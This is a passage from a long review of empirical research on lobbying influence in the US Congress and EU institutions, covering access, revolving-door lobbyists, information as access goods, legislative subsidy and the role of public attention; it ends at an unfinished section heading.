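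The result may not apply to all officials. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. The two results are compatible, because clerks have a legal duty to handle records requests, while congressional offices can refuse a meeting. According to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, access has little value in itself, and groups want it as a way to influence the drafting and markup of bills.

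Clients may pay lobbyists for their expertise or for their contacts. Many lobbyists used to work for a legislator and left with both. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated the two by tracking the incomes of former Senate staff who had become lobbyists, after their old boss left the Senate. The senator's departure doesn't change what the lobbyist knows about tax or farming, so a drop in income must come from the lost contact. Income fell by 24%, immediately and for a long time, and it fell further if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at about $177,000 a year in their own account of the research. The drop also appears in a small set of cases where the senator left unexpectedly, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), so clients anticipating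 a retirement can't fully explain it.

These are fees, and clients can overpay. A well-connected lobbyist who is good at selling herself would show the same pattern even if her clients got nothing. Knowing how one senator thinks is also a kind of knowledge, though it loses its value when the senator leaves office.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, found that when a friendly legislator moved to a new committee, such as from health to defence, lobbyists tended to follow the legislator to the new subject. If they sold expertise, they would have stayed with the old one. Expertise did matter for one group, specialists whom politicians of the opposite party also listened to. Still, the premium in lobbyists' pay was more consistent for connections than for expertise.

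This counts against the view that technical information brings influence, but it doesn't refute it. Legislators short of time may listen to facts only from people they trust, so experts may need connections to be heard. Private clients pay for connections because connections are scarcer than expertise in Washington. Pay data also leave out unpaid work, such as a scientist briefing a committee for free.

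### Which bills move

A persuaded legislator can help long before a vote. Of Kang's 538 energy policies, 387 (72%) never reached the floor of either chamber. Researchers know less about this stage than about votes. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, point out that many studies cover how individual legislators behave but few connect lobbying to a bill's final outcome, partly because few legislatures publish who lobbied on each bill. They studied Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where the records show which position each organisation took. Federal lobbying reports don't, so Kang had to infer the coalitions' positions from their businesses, letters and public statements.

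Lobbying may matter more when the agenda is set than when members vote, if the chairs and leaders who control the agenda rarely schedule a bill they expect to lose. Most doubtful bills would then be dropped before a vote, and researchers who study votes would see only the rest. This may explain why decades of research on votes in Congress found so little effect of money. Influencing the agenda is also easier than winning a vote, because a lobbyist needs to persuade a chair or a few leaders rather than a majority, and a chair who leaves a bill off the schedule seldom has to defend the decision in public.

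Kang's raw counts fit this argument but don't prove it. Of the 188 policies that all four coalitions lobbied on, 23% became law, against 0.6% of the other 350. But coalitions choose what to lobby on, and they may prefer policies that already look likely to advance. Kang's estimates also cover only policies that were introduced, and Kang warns that lobbying may affect which ones are. If so, the effect of 0.054 points understates lobbyists' influence. The 98-issue study also leaves out this earlier stage.

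### The kind of provision that money buys

In each case with large returns, the benefit went to a few companies or institutions that knew what it was worth, while the cost was spread across everyone else. An average university earmark of $1.92 million costs about two cents per American household, which is too little for anyone to complain to a senator about. The provisions were also part of larger bills that Congress wanted to pass for other reasons, so no member had to vote for the tax holiday or the solar credit on its own.

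Opponents were weak or had been given a benefit of their own. The exporters who might have competed with the tax holiday for the $50 billion received their own deduction. Kang's energy policies are the exception. Both sides lobbied on 167 of them, but the opposing efforts cancelled only about 20% of each other's effect. Most of the provisions also needed a particular person in the right position, such as a member of the Appropriations Committee, and money did little for a university without one.

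Public inattention could explain these findings, but that is an inference. Researchers chose tax breaks and earmarks because their dollar value can be measured, not to compare quiet provisions with prominent ones. Research on how public attention affects business success tests the explanation more directly. The choice of cases also means that the evidence of large returns comes almost entirely from provisions that hand out money. A definition that exempts a company from an AI safety rule could be worth as much to that company as a tax break, but no company reports its value in audited accounts. Such a clause may also have opponents who read drafts closely, and the earmark and tax studies provide little evidence of how effective lobbying money is against them.

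## The view that technical information buys influence, tested in EU committees

People who write technical rules have to learn how the regulated business works, often from the business itself. One view is that this dependence gives knowledgeable groups influence over the rules that spending alone would not. The EU is a good place to test this view because its laws are technical, its staffs are small, and researchers have interviewed hundreds of the people involved. Most of this research measures access to policymakers, and far fewer studies check whether the groups that supplied information got the policy they wanted.

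### Small staffs and technical laws

Commission officials write the first draft of an EU law, which requires detailed knowledge of a market. According to *A Comparative Study of Business Lobbying in the European Parliament* (Bouwen, 2002), the Commission has had too few staff and too little money to produce this knowledge itself, so its officials depend on outsiders for it.

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) start from a finished draft, but they still have to judge and amend it. Marshall (2010), who studied lobbying in three of the Parliament's committees, points out that MEPs have less help than members of national parliaments and deal with more technical laws. A rapporteur usually writes the draft report with a personal assistant and one or two officials from the committee's secretariat, its permanent staff.

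The secretariat is also less independent than it looks. In a later article, Marshall found that rapporteurs rely on these officials to check what lobbyists tell them. But the officials are generalists, and the permanent ones served an average of 22 months between 2004 and 2009. They learn about a subject by asking the Commission and well-established lobby groups. Three of the six officials then working for the economic committee were on loan from organisations such as national central banks and financial regulators, which were among the committee's most active lobbyists. A rapporteur can therefore get the same information from both a lobbyist and an official whom the rapporteur regards as neutral.

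### Access goods

Bouwen treats lobbying as a trade. Businesses want access to the EU institutions, and the institutions want information they need to do their jobs. He calls this information "access goods" and distinguishes three kinds:

- **Expert knowledge** is technical know-how about a market. For example, Barclays can explain how a rule on the capital that banks must hold would work in a commercial bank.
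- **Information about the European interest** covers what a whole industry wants across the EU. The European Banking Federation can supply this for banks.
- **Information about the domestic interest** covers what an industry wants in one country. The Belgian Bankers Association can supply this for Belgium.

Large firms are best at supplying expert knowledge, because they work in the market every day and their managers can approve an answer quickly. Associations know less detail and respond more slowly, because a European association has to consult national associations, which have to consult companies. But they can credibly report what their industry wants. Consultants have little to offer, because they have no interest of their own to represent and few of those in Brussels specialise.

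The information each institution wants depends on its job. Commission officials draft the law, so they should want expert knowledge most. MEPs receive a proposal that is already technically detailed and have to assess it for Europe as a whole, so they should want to know the European interest first. The domestic interest should come second, because voters at home elect them, and expert knowledge last. Ministers in the Council bargain for their countries, so they should mainly want to know the domestic interest. Bouwen predicted that each institution would give the most access to whoever was best at supplying the information it needed most.

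Bouwen tested this in 2000 and 2001 on people who worked on EU financial services law. He interviewed 27 members of the Parliament's economic committee (or, in four cases, their chief assistants), 22 Commission officials and 14 of the attachés who negotiate for member states in the Council. Each ranked four kinds of business lobbyist by how useful and how regular their contacts were. Bouwen then scored each kind by how often it ranked above each of the others. Consultants scored zero because they came last in all three institutions.

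| Institution | Predicted order of access | Observed order, with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | European associations, national associations, firms | European associations (1.71), national associations (1.69), firms (0.80), consultants (0) |
| Commission | Firms, European associations, national associations | European associations (2.16), firms (1.80), national associations (1.12), consultants (0) |
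| Council | National associations and leading national firms, European associations, other firms | National associations (1.91), firms (1.46), European associations (0.10), consultants (0) |

Bouwen also wrote up the economic committee separately, using these 27 interviews and 14 exploratory ones. As he expected, associations had far more access to the committee than single firms or consultants did, but he was surprised that national associations did as well as European ones. Of the 25 people who gave a ranking, 12 put European associations first and nine put national associations first. Counting first and second places together, national associations lead by 22 to 21. Bouwen attributes this to national associations having learned to operate at the European level.

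His theory failed more clearly in the Commission. It implied that officials there would rank firms first, because firms have the expert knowledge that drafting requires. Instead, 15 of the 22 officials ranked European associations first and only six ranked firms first, although the associations had a reputation for being divided, short of money and slow to answer.

Bouwen's findings are some evidence against the view that technical expertise gets lobbyists access. Large firms know the most about how a rule would work, yet they had less access than European associations in the Commission and less than both European and national associations in the Parliament. Expertise may still have counted for something in the Commission, where firms had clearly better access than national associations. Bouwen also inferred the information each organisation supplied from its type, without measuring it, and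 an MEP might prefer associations for another reason, such as a meeting with a trade body being easier to defend than a meeting with one bank. He interviewed people about business lobbyists in a single sector, so the ranking may not carry over to a law like the EU AI Act, on which universities and charities also lobbied.

Other research on access gives information a smaller role. Eising (2007) found that access to the EU institutions depends on a group's resources, on how European and national associations divide the work, and on whether the group mobilises politically. He also found the Parliament more responsive to public debate than the Commission. However, experts without an industry behind them also get access. In *Between Cheap Talk and Epistocracy*, Coen and Katsaitis (2018) studied everyone who took part in the hearings of three parliamentary committees from 2009 to 2014. A core of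 groups representing the dominant constituencies had the most access, but research organisations had a special place as experts, and their presence made the debates less political. Taking part in a hearing doesn't guarantee influence over the legislation, though, because MEPs can listen to researchers and then ignore their advice.

Bouwen himself treats access as necessary for influence but not as proof of it.

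### Lobbying as help for allies

In March 2007, a Danish intern named Maja Kluger Rasmussen was taking notes at a meeting of the European Parliament's transport committee when several MEPs complained that a colleague had tabled an amendment without removing the logo of the company that had drafted it. She tells the story at the start of her doctoral thesis, *The Influence of Interest Groups in the European Parliament* (Rasmussen 2012).

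Although it looks as if the company had captured the MEP, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that legislators accept this kind of help because they already want the same thing and are short of time. Their theory concerns the US Congress, where researchers had long noticed that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Lobbyists trying to buy votes or change minds would concentrate on the undecided instead. The vote-buying explanation also implies implausibly low prices. By one careful estimate, farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill with only $180 in extra contributions, which would mean almost anyone could afford a vote.

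Hall and Deardorff assume that influencing a policy takes work, and that legislators have limited time and staff and care about several issues, some more than others. They also assume that lobbyists are specialists with time to spare for one issue. Under these assumptions, a lobbyist can help a friendly legislator get more done without changing her opinions. The help may be a policy analysis, a speech, a draft amendment or a count of likely votes.

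The form of the help matters. Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours of staff time a week and always puts 10% of its capacity into fisheries. A lobbyist writes a fisheries speech that would have taken the staff 10 hours. The office now has the equivalent of 110 hours and puts 11 of them into fisheries. Fisheries gains only one hour, because the staff spend nine of the 10 hours they saved on other things. For a legislator who puts 60% of her capacity into fisheries, the same help would add six hours, which is why lobbyists help their strongest allies most.

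Lobbyists get more for their effort if the office can use the help only by working on fisheries too. If the lobbyist matches every staff hour with one of her own, and the staff keep to their 10 hours, fisheries gets 20. The lobbyist has again given 10 hours, but this time the total work on fisheries rises by all 10. The office may even move staff to fisheries from other issues, because each staff hour there now achieves twice as much. Hall and Deardorff call this a matching grant and think it is closer to real life. Typically a lobbyist brings a good idea for an amendment, and the legislator tells an assistant to drop what he is doing and work out the details with her.

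On this theory, lobbyists should help committee leaders and others who can get a lot done with a given effort. They should not help opponents, and should rarely help undecided legislators, who might waste the help. Legislators should also welcome like-minded groups without money to give or voters to mobilise. Hall and Deardorff mention the Cato Institute and the Center for Science in the Public Interest as groups that regularly lobby or brief officials, though few such organisations have a PAC. Later work by Hall and Miler applies the idea to agencies. Legislators seldom have the staff or the incentive to challenge an agency's decisions, and lobbyists make it easier for those who want to.

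This is a good argument for technical policy work, but even an excellent draft rule helps only if a legislator already wants something like it. That legislator's extra effort may still not succeed, since opponents can help their own allies. The patterns that Hall and Deardorff explain would also appear if legislators refused to see people they disagree with.

### The inner circle of a committee

In the European Parliament, lobbyists can't always lobby only their allies, because one rapporteur writes the draft report and may well oppose them. Marshall interviewed 94 lobbyists who regularly worked on committee business, two thirds of them in financial services. All 81 who answered a question about timing said they would ideally start before the draft report was finished. He also asked some of them what they did when the rapporteur opposed them. Of the 48 who could say, 25 always made their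 case to the rapporteur anyway, and none always avoided the rapporteur.

Rapporteurs have a reason to listen to lobbyists, because they need a committee majority and a concession to the other side can help secure it. Lobbyists may also threaten them. One Socialist MEP told Marshall that lobbyists warned him his report would be "picked apart during committee" if he left out their position.

After the draft is published, any member can propose amendments, and lobbyists return to sympathetic MEPs. Of the 77 who answered, 47 said that they never asked an unsympathetic MEP for help at this stage. Hall and Deardorff's theory therefore fits the amendment stage fairly well but the drafting stage badly. Lobbyists also can't be sure which party groups will be on the winning side, because no group in the Parliament has a majority. *Explaining interest group interactions with party group members* argues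 that this gives them a strong incentive to brief groups that are not their natural allies.

Marshall also obtained unpublished voting lists for five financial laws. The rapporteurs' drafts contained 699 amendments, many of them purely administrative. There were 2,155 other amendments, and the committee accepted about 1,330 of them in full or in part. Ten MEPs were responsible for 56% of the accepted ones. Just over half of those amendments came from MEPs who were not committee chairs, vice-chairs or party coordinators, so a member can become powerful in a committee by knowing the subject. The MEPs whom lobbyists named as most influential tended to be those with the most accepted amendments.

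Influential MEPs also expect better information, because they have a reputation to protect. Marshall asked lobbyists whether they sometimes took a request to a less influential member because it was more suitable. Of the 44 who answered, 38 said yes, and he concludes that they save weak material for MEPs who won't mind. Half of those he asked gave no answer, and the question annoyed some of them.

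This is useful evidence that the quality of information affects whom a lobbyist approaches, but it is weaker evidence about results. An amendment that fixes a cross-reference counts the same as one that changes a threshold, and the lists don't show which amendments lobbyists wrote. A lobbyist from the insurance industry told Marshall that finding an MEP to table an amendment was never a problem, but finding one who could persuade others to vote for it was.

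### Which officials get which information

In *Pressure and expertise* (2016), De Bruycker asked whether groups in Brussels trade only in expertise or also use information to put pressure on officials. He interviewed 143 lobbyists who had worked on 78 Commission proposals from 2008 to 2010. They gave mostly expert information to civil servants and mostly political information to politicians. Outside lobbying also often centred on political information.

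This fits Bouwen's idea that officials get the kind of information their job requires. But De Bruycker set out to explain what information groups supply, and his results don't show whether that information changed any law.

*Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) compares almost 49,000 documents that looked like position papers with about 51,000 speeches in the Parliament from 2014 to 2019 and with tens of thousands of amendments. The documents came from the websites of 2,558 trade associations, unions and non-governmental organisations. A language model summarised the texts, and other software measured how similar the summaries were. The study then discarded pairs that covered the same subject but took opposing positions, such as a speech in favour of a data-transfer agreement with the US and a paper against it.

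No list of true links between lobbies and MEPs exists, so Suresh and colleagues checked their matches against retweets and declared meetings. A linked pair scored higher than an unlinked pair about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the cut-off they chose, the method caught about a third of the retweet links and flagged 5% of the other pairs. With about a million possible pairs and fewer than 9,000 retweet links, most flagged pairs must have had no such link, though the lobby and MEP in many of them may still have agreed.

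Amendments were slightly better than speeches at identifying which lobbies an MEP had met, at least among the strongest matches, while speeches were better at predicting retweets. Suresh and colleagues suggest that amendments reveal less visible relationships because the public rarely reads them. Social and environmental groups matched mainly with MEPs on the left, while groups representing technology, farming and drug companies matched mainly with MEPs on the right.

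We would expect that pattern if lobbyists help their allies, but ordinary ideology would produce it too. A socialist and a trade union can write similar sentences without ever having spoken. Suresh and colleagues therefore define a link as a convergence of views, and they published results only for groups of MEPs to avoid implying that any individual had been influenced.

### Does information bring success?

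Baroni's conference paper *Information Supply and Interest Group Success in the European Parliament* is the closest test of whether information gets results in the Parliament. Baroni compared what groups wanted with what the committees wrote on 56 disputed issues in 29 proposals. Groups that supplied more technical information did better in both the rapporteur's draft report and the report the committee adopted. Political information helped only with the draft.

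Baroni also expected information to matter more on issues where the committee needed it more, but found no evidence of this. That is a problem for the theory that groups gain influence because officials lack knowledge, since groups should then gain most where officials know least. Her measure of need may have been poor, or groups that supply a lot of technical information may have other advantages, such as positions that are easier for a majority to accept. A committee report is also only the Parliament's opening position, which the negotiators may trade away in trilogues.

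*Speaking for the People?* (Flöthe 2019), a larger study outside the EU institutions, directly compares the two kinds of information. It covers 50 policy issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK, ranging from the retirement age to coal subsidies. Flöthe surveyed 1,410 groups and other advocates who had been active on these issues, and 380 answered the relevant questions. They reported how often they had used expert information (arguments about facts, feasibility, economic effects and law) and information about public preferences (arguments about public support, fairness and morality). They also rated their own impact on the decision from 1 to 11.

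Groups that scored one point higher on the five-point scale for expert information rated their impact 1.03 points higher. Groups that scored one point higher on information about public preferences rated their impact 0.43 points lower. Flöthe controlled for spending, media attention, allies and public support, among other things.

People may remember their case as better informed if they feel they won, and as resting more on principle if they lost. Flöthe therefore repeated the analysis with preference attainment, which here means whether the final policy matched what the group wanted. The predicted chance of success rose from 40% for groups that relied almost entirely on public preferences to 73% for those that relied almost entirely on expert information. Most groups supply a mixture, so a typical group that added some technical detail would gain much less. The link is also fragile, because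 it became statistically significant only after Flöthe controlled for the groups' spending and the share of advocates on their side.

The negative result for public preferences appeared only when Flöthe controlled for media attention or expert information. She suspects that weaker groups rely on telling politicians what voters think because they have little else to offer, so the result doesn't mean that doing this harms them. Politicians also learn what voters think from polls, letters and constituency visits, so they need lobbyists less for this than for technical facts.

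Like Baroni, Flöthe looked for conditions that would make information more valuable and found none. Expert information was no more strongly linked to success on regulatory issues, where officials should need it most, than on other issues. Information about public preferences did not help more when an issue was salient or when most of the public agreed with the group.

Some of the benefit of information probably goes to a whole side. Flöthe's review of earlier work cites Klüver's finding that lobbying coalitions, meaning groups that want the same outcome on an issue, were more successful if they supplied more information than other coalitions. If so, the value of one more expert depends on what her allies have already provided. The tenth briefing paper on a bank capital rule may add nothing, while the only usable draft on a neglected subject could matter a great deal. The review also cites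 Dür and colleagues, who found that the Commission's position moved closer to that of groups that gave it technical information, and Burstein and Hirsh, who found a link between supporters' evidence that a proposal would work and whether it became law.

Expert information costs money to produce, so spending may still affect influence indirectly. Flöthe's *The costs of interest representation* (2019) used the same 50 issues and found that groups with more to spend supplied more expert information. A carmaker knows what its cars emit but not what the fumes do to people's lungs, and it can pay scientists to find out. Her other study found that spending had little or no effect on success, but that estimate compares groups that supplied the same amount of expert information, so it leaves out any influence that groups gained by paying for research. Groups that were good at representing and mobilising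 their members also supplied more expert information, whatever they spent.

In all these studies, even better controls couldn't fully separate the effect of expert information from the quality of the proposal it supports. A group with a workable proposal has more favourable facts to offer, and the proposal may pass on its merits. To separate the two, researchers would have to give expert information to some officials at random and withhold it from others, and none of the studies of EU institutions did this.

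Flöthe's survey also found that a group's media attention was linked to its perceived impact almost as strongly as its expert information was, which fits poorly with the idea that policy is a matter for experts. Each additional point on the media attention scale was associated with 0.91 more points of perceived impact. Some groups may have counted the headlines themselves as a success, although the question was about political decisions.

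## The view that public attention decides who wins

Media attention was associated with success in Flöthe's survey, so a group short of money and expertise might do better by drawing more people in. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider made this argument in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He thought most political fights begin between a few people, and the outcome depends on which bystanders join. The losing side therefore has reason to widen the fight, since newcomers might change the balance, while the winning side wants to keep it private.

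Schattschneider thought that lobby groups do not balance each other if left alone, because the poor and the unemployed mostly have no lobby. *Who cares about the lobbying agenda?* (Kimball, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2012) takes as a starting point his line that "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent". In its strong form, the view holds that money and expertise both bring influence while voters are looking elsewhere, and that both lose much of their value once voters pay attention.

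### Quiet politics

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, explains how this might work. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers wanted different rules in each country, and they got them, often against substantial political opposition. Neither the party in government nor the coalition of interests explained the differences between countries.

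Few voters care about takeover law, so legislators and reporters gain little by learning how it works and defer to managers, who already understand it. Managers can then frame the problem, and they also sit on the committees that draft the rules. While voters are indifferent, reforming politicians and big investors have no comparable tools to use against them. Culpepper attributes managers' political influence to these tools rather than to campaign donations. His argument overlaps with the view that technical information gives groups influence, but he expects that influence to last only while voters remain indifferent.

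A review of his book, *Quiet politics* (2011), describes one of its Dutch cases. Dutch companies had strong defences against takeovers, such as the right to issue special shares to a friendly foundation when an unwelcome bidder appeared. In 1997 the Peters Committee set out to write a voluntary code of good practice for running companies. A former chief executive chaired it, and its members came from the association of listed companies, the pension funds and the Amsterdam Stock Exchange, with none from the unions. Companies essentially ignored the committee's forty recommendations.

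Scholars of corporate finance treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper thinks the managers got what they wanted most, because their takeover defences survived. The voluntary code did them no harm, and it may have made a law seem less urgent.

Culpepper argues that these advantages disappear when a dull subject suddenly matters to voters. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the public learned that accounting firms had conflicts of interest when they audited their own clients. That gave politicians a reason to take up the subject and business reporters a reason to learn the details. Culpepper traces a similar change in the debate over executive pay.

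The four-country comparison is good evidence that managers got their way on takeovers, but weaker evidence that public inattention was the reason, because takeovers drew little attention in all four countries. The contrast with a high-attention issue has to come from executive pay, which differs from takeover law in other ways too. Anyone can have an opinion about a chief executive's salary without knowing any company law, so managers' expertise would count for less there even if newspapers ignored the subject.

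### Money on quiet and noisy issues

A direct test needs many issues with different amounts of attention. Stevens and De Bruycker (2020), in *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media*, surveyed 183 lobbyists who had worked on 41 EU issues between June 2017 and August 2018. They counted a group as influential if it said it had significantly affected the decision and at least one other group named it as influential. They measured a group's resources by its staff numbers and estimated how much resources mattered at different levels of media attention, controlling for the group's position, type, allies and media access, among other factors.

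On issues that got little public attention, a group with one staff member had a 3% chance of being influential, compared with 70% for a group with 50. On highly salient issues, the small group's chance was 25% and the large group's was 7%. Stevens and De Bruycker attribute this reversal to a change in what officials need. When an issue gets little attention, officials depend on wealthy groups for expert information, which is expensive to produce. When it gets a lot, they want to know how the public will react, and a small group can often tell them that without spending much.

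If these numbers are roughly right, attention raises a small group's chances about eightfold, though the group still fails three times out of four. But the numbers are predictions from a statistical model, and 183 responses across 41 issues are too few to estimate the chances of very large and very small groups precisely. The measure of influence also partly reflects reputation. A small group that is often in the news may look more influential to other lobbyists than it is, although the control for media access should remove some of this effect.

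In the paper's own example, a group's reputation for influence differed from its results. The proposed tax on financial transactions drew heavy press coverage. The European Network on Debt and Development, with five staff, was seen as influential on it, while a savings banks' association with more than 30 staff in Brussels was not. But EU governments had still not agreed on the tax by 2020, so the banks, which opposed it, got the outcome they wanted.

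### When business loses in Brussels

In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) measured interest groups' success by policy outcomes rather than reputation. They interviewed the officials responsible for 70 laws that the Commission had proposed between 2008 and 2010. The officials identified 112 disputed issues and 1,043 participants from outside government, including 651 businesses or business associations. For each issue, the official placed every group's position on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the final outcome and the "reversion point", where policy would have ended up without a new law. The team checked 251 of the groups' positions against documents the groups had submitted, and the two sources agreed closely.

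A group's success is its distance from the reversion point (the policy if no law passes) minus its distance from the outcome. In a dispute over noise limits for car tyres, manufacturers wanted no tightening (0) and environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all tyres (100). The reversion point was 0 and the outcome was 75. The manufacturers would have got what they wanted without a law but ended up 75 points away, so they scored −75. The environmental groups went from 100 points away to 25, so they scored +75.

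By this measure 65% of citizen groups gained and 12% lost, counting only changes of more than five points. Among businesses 39% gained and 44% lost. The average scores vary with the type of issue:

| Issues | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.8 | 25.2 |
| High conflict between groups | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Low conflict between groups | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Parliament had equal powers with the Council | −2.6 | 30.8 |
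| Other procedures, mostly with Parliament only consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |

Much of the gap comes from the two sides' starting positions. Most EU proposals regulate markets, which businesses tend to oppose and citizen groups tend to want. Commission proposals usually become law. Of the 125 it made in 2008, 108 had been completed when Dür and colleagues wrote, and only eight had lapsed or been withdrawn. In the American study of 98 issues, policy had not changed on 58 after four years. A business that defends the status quo is therefore in a far better position in Washington than in Brussels.

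A score of −2 also doesn't mean that businesses did badly in absolute terms. On the median issue, businesses wanted 27, citizen groups wanted 100, and the outcome was 50, so the law ended up closer to what businesses wanted. Businesses may also have kept other proposals off the agenda. The authors acknowledge that they could not observe this.

Their result on conflict partly supports Schattschneider. In the full statistical model, businesses and citizen groups did equally well when conflict was low, and each 10-point increase in conflict lowered the predicted business score by about nine points. Part of this is arithmetic, because conflict is measured as the spread of the groups' positions, and groups that all want the same thing must get the same score. But that doesn't explain why businesses were the ones that lost when positions diverged. The model also shows almost no gain for citizen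 groups as conflict rises, so conflict seems to hurt businesses more than it helps their opponents.

Dür and colleagues also tested media attention, as distinct from conflict, by counting reports in five newspapers, and found no link between attention and success. This is weak evidence against the view that attention decides who wins, because the test measured only the average effect across groups. It would show no link if attention helped citizen groups as much as it hurt businesses. Nearly all the proposals had also appeared in at least two of the five newspapers, because the team used press coverage to filter out purely procedural laws. The sample therefore mostly lacks the quietest issues, where Culpepper would expect business to do best. A later book by the same three researchers, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, concludes that business is no more influential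 than other interests in EU policy.

### Does the public get what it wants?

Attention helps the weaker side only if politicians respond to what the public wants. *With a little help from the people?* (Anne Rasmussen, Mader and Reher, 2017) compared public opinion, advocates' positions and policy outcomes on 50 issues in the five countries that Flöthe studied. Advocates did better when the public agreed with them, but the size of the effect depended on how many advocates were active on the issue. Public support made no difference for some of the lobbyists that people fear most. The researchers took the advocates' positions from news reports, so the data omit lobbyists who stayed out of the news.

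*Responding to whom?* (Rasmussen and Otjes, 2024) gives cleaner evidence from an experiment on how politicians respond to the public and to interest groups. According to King's College London's *Lobby groups not as impactful as public opinion*, the more people were for or against a proposal, the more likely politicians were to take the same position. Interest groups moved them much less, except groups that shared their ideology. But politicians in an experiment are told what the public thinks, while on most real issues they have no poll to look at. Taking a position in an experiment also has no real consequences for them.

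The best-known evidence against public influence comes from the United States. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy issues from 1981 to 2002. According to The Journalist's Resource, its database covers the positions of voters and interest groups and whether policy followed them. The paper compared middle-income people with people near the top of the income scale, who stood in for economic elites. Proposals that one in five of the affluent supported became policy about 18% of the time, and those that four in five supported did so about 45% of the time. After accounting for the affluent and interest groups, the paper found that support among average citizens made almost no difference to whether a proposal became policy.

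Bashir (2015) re-examined this result and argued that the method understates the influence of average citizens. One difficulty is that the two income groups mostly agree. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.78, and when two causes are so closely correlated, a regression can easily attribute to one of them an effect that both produced. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, used the same data to examine the 185 cases, about a tenth of the total, in which majorities of the two groups disagreed. The affluent got their way in 53% of them, similar to the 52% success rate of the better-funded side in the American lobbying study.

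Neither version reveals much about salience. Gilens and Page measured how many people supported a policy when a pollster asked, not how much they cared about it. Someone can tell a pollster they support a change in patent law and never think of it again. If politicians respond to voters mainly on the few issues that could lose them votes, an average over 1,779 issues would hide most of the effect.

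### What lobbyists work on and what voters worry about

Few of the issues lobbyists work on attract much public attention. Kimball and colleagues sorted the 98 issues from the American study into 19 subjects and compared them with polls from 1999 to 2002 in which people named the country's most important problem. The correlation between the two lists was −0.01. The public named crime, the economy, education and foreign affairs, while lobbyists worked mostly on health, the environment, transport, finance, defence and science.

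The public and lobbyists often meant different things even under the same heading. More than nine in ten poll respondents who named health wanted comprehensive reform. More than a third of the health issues on the lobbyists' lists were about payments to providers or insurance cover for particular treatments, which respondents never mentioned. All seven economic issues on the lobbyists' lists were about tax, which respondents mentioned far less often than jobs or the state of the economy. Rich and poor people had similar priorities, and neither group's list resembled the lobbyists'.

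Some of the mismatch arises because crime and schools are largely state and local matters in the United States, and the study covered only lobbying in Washington. But the issues were also obscure. More than 70% never appeared on network television news during the study, and half appeared in fewer than 16 articles across 29 major newspapers. Lobbyists very rarely named the public as an obstacle, and more often complained about organised opponents or officials who had no time for them.

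If most lobbying gets little or no public attention, the low-attention conditions Culpepper describes are normal, and expertise and access should usually win. But it also means that public attention can't decide most policy. The 98-issue study found no clear link between salience and change in this same sample, where most issues got little attention.

Attention may have more effect on which subjects officials take up. For *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, Stevens interviewed 37 Commission officials and 148 lobbyists about 56 issues and analysed 818 media articles. Citizen groups had more influence than businesses over what reached the EU's agenda and what stayed off it, but only when they attracted media attention. Businesses did worse when they were in the news. In an earlier article, *Lobbying Across Policy Stages* (2024), Stevens argues that pressure works best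 while the Commission is choosing its priorities, because it then wants to know how much political support a proposal would have. He expects expertise to matter more once officials are deciding what the proposal should contain. If he is right, a campaign can get a law started, but others will have the most influence over its clauses.

### The limits of attention

Money can still help lobbyists when the public is paying attention. *Affluence, congruence and lobbying success in EU climate policy* covers six climate issues from a period when hundreds of thousands of Europeans were marching for tougher measures. Groups were more likely to get what they wanted if they had more resources, and also if public opinion was on their side. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that large groups do worse than small ones on issues that get a lot of public attention, though six issues is a small sample.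 Another EU study, *The people versus the money*, argues that money and public support work together and predicts that groups that are already well funded will benefit most.

*Blessing or curse for advocacy?* argues that publicity can help or hurt advocacy groups, depending on the circumstances. One danger is that the issue becomes partisan. Frances Lee, in *Beyond Ideology* (2009), found that US senators divided more along party lines on subjects the president had taken up, including subjects with no obvious ideological content. A technical proposal with quiet support in both parties can lose one party's support when it becomes well known. That may be enough to kill it in the Senate, where it would need 60 votes. Opponents who would have accepted a compromise in private may also be embarrassed to back down in front of their supporters.

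When voters do force a response, they may get a rule that does little. In 1993, after public anger over executive pay, Congress stopped companies from deducting more than $1 million of a top executive's annual pay from their taxable profits. It exempted performance-based pay, which could include stock options. Companies shifted towards options, and executive pay kept rising through the 1990s. Voters had noticed the cap, but the exemption was a matter for tax specialists. Growing public opposition to AI could have a similar result if it produces a law whose definitions only the affected companies read closely.

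The greatest practical difficulty is that groups can seldom create attention when they want it. Only four of the 98 American issues had a television advertising campaign. Dür and colleagues believe that interest groups, and citizen groups in particular, usually lack the capacity to widen a conflict at will, and they treat the level of conflict as a given. *Policy Influence* also reports little evidence that mass campaigns aimed at US agencies make lobbying more successful. The accounting industry came under public scrutiny because Enron collapsed, which no campaigner could have arranged. A group that already had a workable proposal when the scandal broke was in a much better position than one that had to start drafting.

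## Why studies of lobbying disagree

The four views conflict partly because researchers count different things as an effect of lobbying, so two careful people can study the same bill and disagree about whether lobbying mattered. Suppose legislators in twenty American states introduce the same bill, requiring companies that sell home batteries to report every battery fire to a state safety agency within three days. The battery makers oppose it, and a firefighters' union and a consumer group support it.

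### Lobbying follows the threat

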